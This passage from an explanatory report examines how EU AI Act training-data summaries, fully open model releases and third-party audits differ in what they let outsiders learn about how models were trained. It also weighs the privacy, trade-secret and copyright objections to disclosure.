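The duty began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Models released before the duty began have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in January 2026, one of which wasn't labelled as such. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, they and their colleagues had found 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement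 day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and includes another 46 models that the lab thinks should have a summary but don't. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent formal requests for information in late August to more than 30 companies that hadn't published their summaries.

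Many of the new summaries contain little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a regularly updated collection of web pages, but doesn't specify which versions OpenAI used. It gives categories such as "legal and government resources" where the template calls for a list of domains. It also applies to all later releases of the model, so it doesn't show what changed between two versions. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab's method treats optional fields as mandatory, so these grades don't exactly measure legal compliance. Even a perfect summary would not be enough for retraining, because the template doesn't cover the architecture, code or training settings.

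It also doesn't cover the bank, because the bank's loan model is not a general-purpose one. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and applies separate rules to them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027.

### Fully open models

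A few developers publish nearly everything. Pythia's public training text and saved copies, for example, made the pronoun experiment and the study of memorisation possible. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer family of language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, from the same project as the OLMo models in earlier experiments. Its developers released the data, code and saved copies for every stage of training, along with training logs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another such release, from September 2026, of a model built on hardware from the chip maker AMD. That model has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token.

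The difference from the European summaries is large:

| Needed to retrain the model | EU template | GPT-6 Astra summary | Olmo 3 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Main sources | One dataset named, others described | Full datasets |
| Mix of sources | Not required | Not given | Published |
| Architecture and training code | Not required | Not given | Published |
| Saved copies from during training | Not required | Not given | Published |

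A model may also be called "open" when only part of its training is public. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a research agent whose developers published how they trained it. They started from another organisation's model, whose original training data and recipe are not fully available. Outsiders can therefore investigate what the later training did, but not which behaviours the agent inherited from the original model's training data.

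Even fully open models still need checks and further runs. Tang and colleagues could find the mistake in a released set of Pythia models only because those models were public. Most releases also include just one run of each model, so anyone who wants to know how much the seed matters has to train it again with other seeds.

### What outsiders can answer with each level of access

| Access | Fixed-model questions | Training questions | Class questions |
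|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Most questions about outputs | Very few | How the available models behave |
| Open weights | The same, with better searches and a copy that can't change | Effects of further training | Whether further training affects different models alike |
| Full recipe, including data and saved copies | The same | Estimated effects of the original training data | How behaviour varies with known differences in recipe |
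| Full recipe and the means to retrain | The same | Measured effects of changes to the recipe | Whether those effects recur across recipes |

A regulator who can only query the bank's model could carry out the first half of the auditor's experiment by submitting each application twice. But the regulator would need realistic applications, which the bank has and most outsiders don't, and the bank would have to keep the same version of the model running throughout. Queries can answer almost no questions about training. One exception is whether a model was trained on certain material. Comparing its performance on problems from before and after its cutoff date can sometimes suggest that it was.

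Open weights solve the problem of changing versions, because an outsider can keep a copy. They also make stronger searches possible, such as a counterfactual map, which requires the thresholds inside the forest. Anyone can also train the model further to find out how it responds to new data, though that doesn't show how the model acquired its present behaviour.

Someone with the full recipe but little computing power can use influence functions to estimate which training examples contributed to a behaviour. With saved copies of the model, they can also make before-and-after comparisons, as Lesci and colleagues did to measure memorisation. A well-funded laboratory without the recipe can train many models of its own, but applying the results to someone else's model requires a class claim about models of that kind. Applying results from Olmo 3, whose largest model has 32 billion parameters,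 to the leading commercial systems also requires a class claim.

### Disclosure, secrecy and audits

People outside a company have good reasons to want this information. A Hungarian publisher sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and the national court asked the EU's Court of Justice about both training and the chatbot's answers. Szpunar (2026), in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court in November that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Publishers can hardly support that assumption if developers don't reveal what they trained on.

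Companies also have reasons for secrecy. How a developer chooses and mixes its data may be among its most valuable discoveries, and competitors could copy the method immediately if it were published. The Commission designed its template to protect such secrets. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a business can survive being much more open, but IBM sells mainly to other companies, whose customers may demand openness, and it may have less to lose than the developers of the most capable models.

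Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing the data itself. The bank can't put 100,000 customers' loan records online, and deleting the names might not be enough, since a combination of age, income and loan date can identify someone. OpenAI states in its summary that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT, depending on their settings. Those conversations shouldn't be published just so that someone can run a retraining experiment.

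Copyright can be a reason for or against disclosing training data. Publishing a dataset can mean distributing copies of other people's work. Naming the sources doesn't involve any copying, but may invite lawsuits. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that developers have become more secretive partly to avoid liability. That is a poor justification, since people with valid claims are among those the disclosure is meant to help.

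These objections all concern the full recipe, especially the data, and are much weaker against the other items in the table of requirements. The bank could publish the population, the change, the number of seeds and the confidence interval without exposing any customer or telling competitors much. Readers would then know exactly what the answer claims, though they would have to trust whoever produced it.

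Trust may be misplaced if the developer designs the experiment, because it can pick the test on which its model looks best, stop after a favourable set of seeds, or choose a distance measure that keeps race out of the explanations. A regulator could prevent much of this by fixing the population, the change, the measure and the number of seeds before the experiment starts, but it would still depend on the developer to run the experiment honestly.

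An auditor with access is better, because the auditor can work on the bank's own computers, publish only totals and averages, and leave the records where they are. Training a small loan model takes little computing power, so the auditor can do all 40 training runs. The AI Office already has some of the necessary powers over general-purpose models. Mondaq reports that it can demand documents and conduct its own evaluations, which is enough for many fixed-model questions. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the Commission has also asked for views on requiring developers to keep records and submit to independent audits. The Commission hasn't committed to either.

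For the largest language models, an auditor is unlikely to get even one full training run, let alone 40. The most useful evidence may be the tests that developers have already run on small models to choose their training data. An auditor could ask for all the results, including the unfavourable ones, and repeat a few of the runs to check them. The answers would state the sizes of the models tested. Applying those answers to the full-sized model would carry the risks that Magnusson and colleagues found, such as effects that change sign as models grow.
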